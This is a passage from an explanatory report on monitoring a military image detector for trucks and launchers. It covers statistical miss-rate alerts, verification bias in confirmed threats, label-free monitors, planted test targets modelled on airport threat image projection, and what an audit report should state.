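It can do this by counting misses among threats that another source has confirmed. Suppose scouts confirm 20 threats a month, and an alert sounds if the detector missed five or more of them. The chance of an alert is the sum, for every *k* from 5 to 20, of

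(number of ways to choose *k* from 20) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*),

where *p* is the true miss rate. The next table shows this chance for three alert levels.

| Alert sounds at | True miss rate 10% | True miss rate 20% | True miss rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses | 13% | 59% | 89% |
| 5 or more misses | 4% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 or more misses | 1% | 20% | 58% |

If a 10% miss rate is normal, an alert at five misses in a month gives a false warning about once every two years and usually catches a rise to 30% within two months. It is poor at catching a rise to 20%. Counting misses over three months makes these smaller rises easier to detect, but the warning can take up to three months. With 60 confirmed threats in that period and an alert at 11 misses, the chance of detecting a 20% miss rate is 68%, and the chance of a false warning is 3% per quarter.

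### Why confirmed threats can mislead

All these figures depend on the confirmed threats being typical of all threats, and they may not be. Suppose 100 threats cross an area in a month, 60 on open roads and 40 under trees. The detector finds 54 of those on the roads and 8 of those under the trees, a detection rate of 62%. Scouts also see better on open roads, so they confirm 30 threats there and only 5 under the trees. If the detector found 27 of the 30 and 1 of the 5, its measured detection rate is 80%. If the enemy then learns to hide from the detector completely when under trees, the true rate falls to 54%, but the measured rate falls only to 77% because the scouts record just one more miss.

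Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, so a method can look better or worse among those patients than it is among everyone. Delays in confirming cases can have a similar effect. In a simulation in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), confirming a positive case took 12 times as long as ruling out a negative one. The detection rate was 86% among the cases confirmed so far, but the true rate was 71%.

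One correction is to check a random sample of all objects, including those that raised no alarm, and weight each checked object. If analysts check one in 100 of the objects that raised no alarm, each missed threat they find counts as about 100. In another simulation in the same work, where the chance of a check depended on the model's decision, the uncorrected detection rate was 43 points too low. Weighting cut the average error to 3 points, but individual estimates varied widely.

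Random checks can easily miss undetected threats because they are rare. In the earlier example of an area with 10,000 objects, 9,882 raised no alarm, and only 2 of those were threats. An analyst who checked 100 of the 9,882 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding either threat. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends checking more heavily where errors are likely. If both missed threats are among the 500 objects that scored just below the threshold, 100 random checks within that group have a 36% chance of finding at least one. But an effective adversarial pattern may push a truck's score close to zero, so some checks should still go to objects with very low scores.

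Other monitors don't need confirmed threats. Some compare new sensor data with the training data, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the shifts they find may not affect performance. For example, the first snow would set off such a monitor even if the detector worked well in snow. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a method that checks for disagreement between models and is designed to ignore harmless shifts. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and a pattern that led all the models to make the same error would cause no disagreement. The National Academies suggest testing the monitor by making a detector fail through a simulated backdoor attack and checking whether the monitor flags the failure.

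### Planted test targets

Airports have long had the same problem, because real bombs in luggage are too rare for anyone to measure a screener's detection rate from them. Instead, software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. TSA's page *Covert Testing* mentions tens of thousands of such images, with regular additions based on intelligence about new threats. Testers also carry dummy bombs through checkpoints.

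A military force could test its system by pasting images of launchers into live drone video, or by driving its own trucks, painted in the enemy's latest pattern, through an area its drones are watching. This avoids the bias of relying on confirmed threats, because the testers know where every target is and can put as many as they like under the trees. If the system detected all of 60 independent planted targets, the new upper bound on its miss rate for targets of that kind would be 5%.

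Pasted images may not look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of them. The screeners found visible flaws in 24%, such as an object that passed through the heel of a shoe, and an unrealistic situation in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful.

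A detector might react to traces of pasting that no person would notice, which could make the measured detection rate too high or too low. Pasted images also skip the lens and the sensor. Real trucks test the whole chain, but they are expensive, an enemy may be watching, and an armed drone might attack one. Crews who know about the test in advance may pay more attention than usual. Testers must also keep the planted images out of the training data, because a detector trained on them will learn to pass the test.

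Planted targets can only copy tricks the testers know about. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, an early report on American airports, TSA regarded its covert tests as a "snapshot" of screeners' ability at one moment, not as a measure of their performance. A force that plants targets every month gets a series of snapshots, which is better, but it still needs scouts and captured vehicles to learn which new tricks to copy.

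### What an audit report should state

An audit report is useful to a commander if it lets others judge how widely the result applies. The next table gives an invented example for a system that detects trucks and launchers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | Version 4.2 with a threshold of 0.50 and the daytime camera; two earlier versions failed |
| Attacks tried | Netting, plain roof boards and computed roof patterns; four people worked for three weeks, and the report lists the attacks that failed |
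| Access given | A full copy of the model and its filter, but not the training images |
| Bounds found | Trucks under netting in clear weather: no misses in 60 independent trials, so at most 5%. Launchers under netting in snow: 3 misses in 60, so at most 12%. Fog: not tested |
| What ends the result | A new model version, threshold or camera; theft of the training images; five or more misses among 20 confirmed threats in a month; in any case, 12 months |

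The list of failed attacks shows how hard the team tried. Tramèr and colleagues complained that published work usually presents only the final, successful attack, so readers cannot learn how anyone found it. With a full list, the next red team can start where the last one stopped. The list would also help an enemy, so the force should guard the report as carefully as the model.

Many events invalidate only part of an audit result. If the auditors had tested launchers only in clear weather, an army that moved to a snow-covered front would have no bound for launchers in snow, but its bounds for clear weather would still apply. But if the enemy stole the training images, it would know more than the red team did, and every bound in the example would need a new test.
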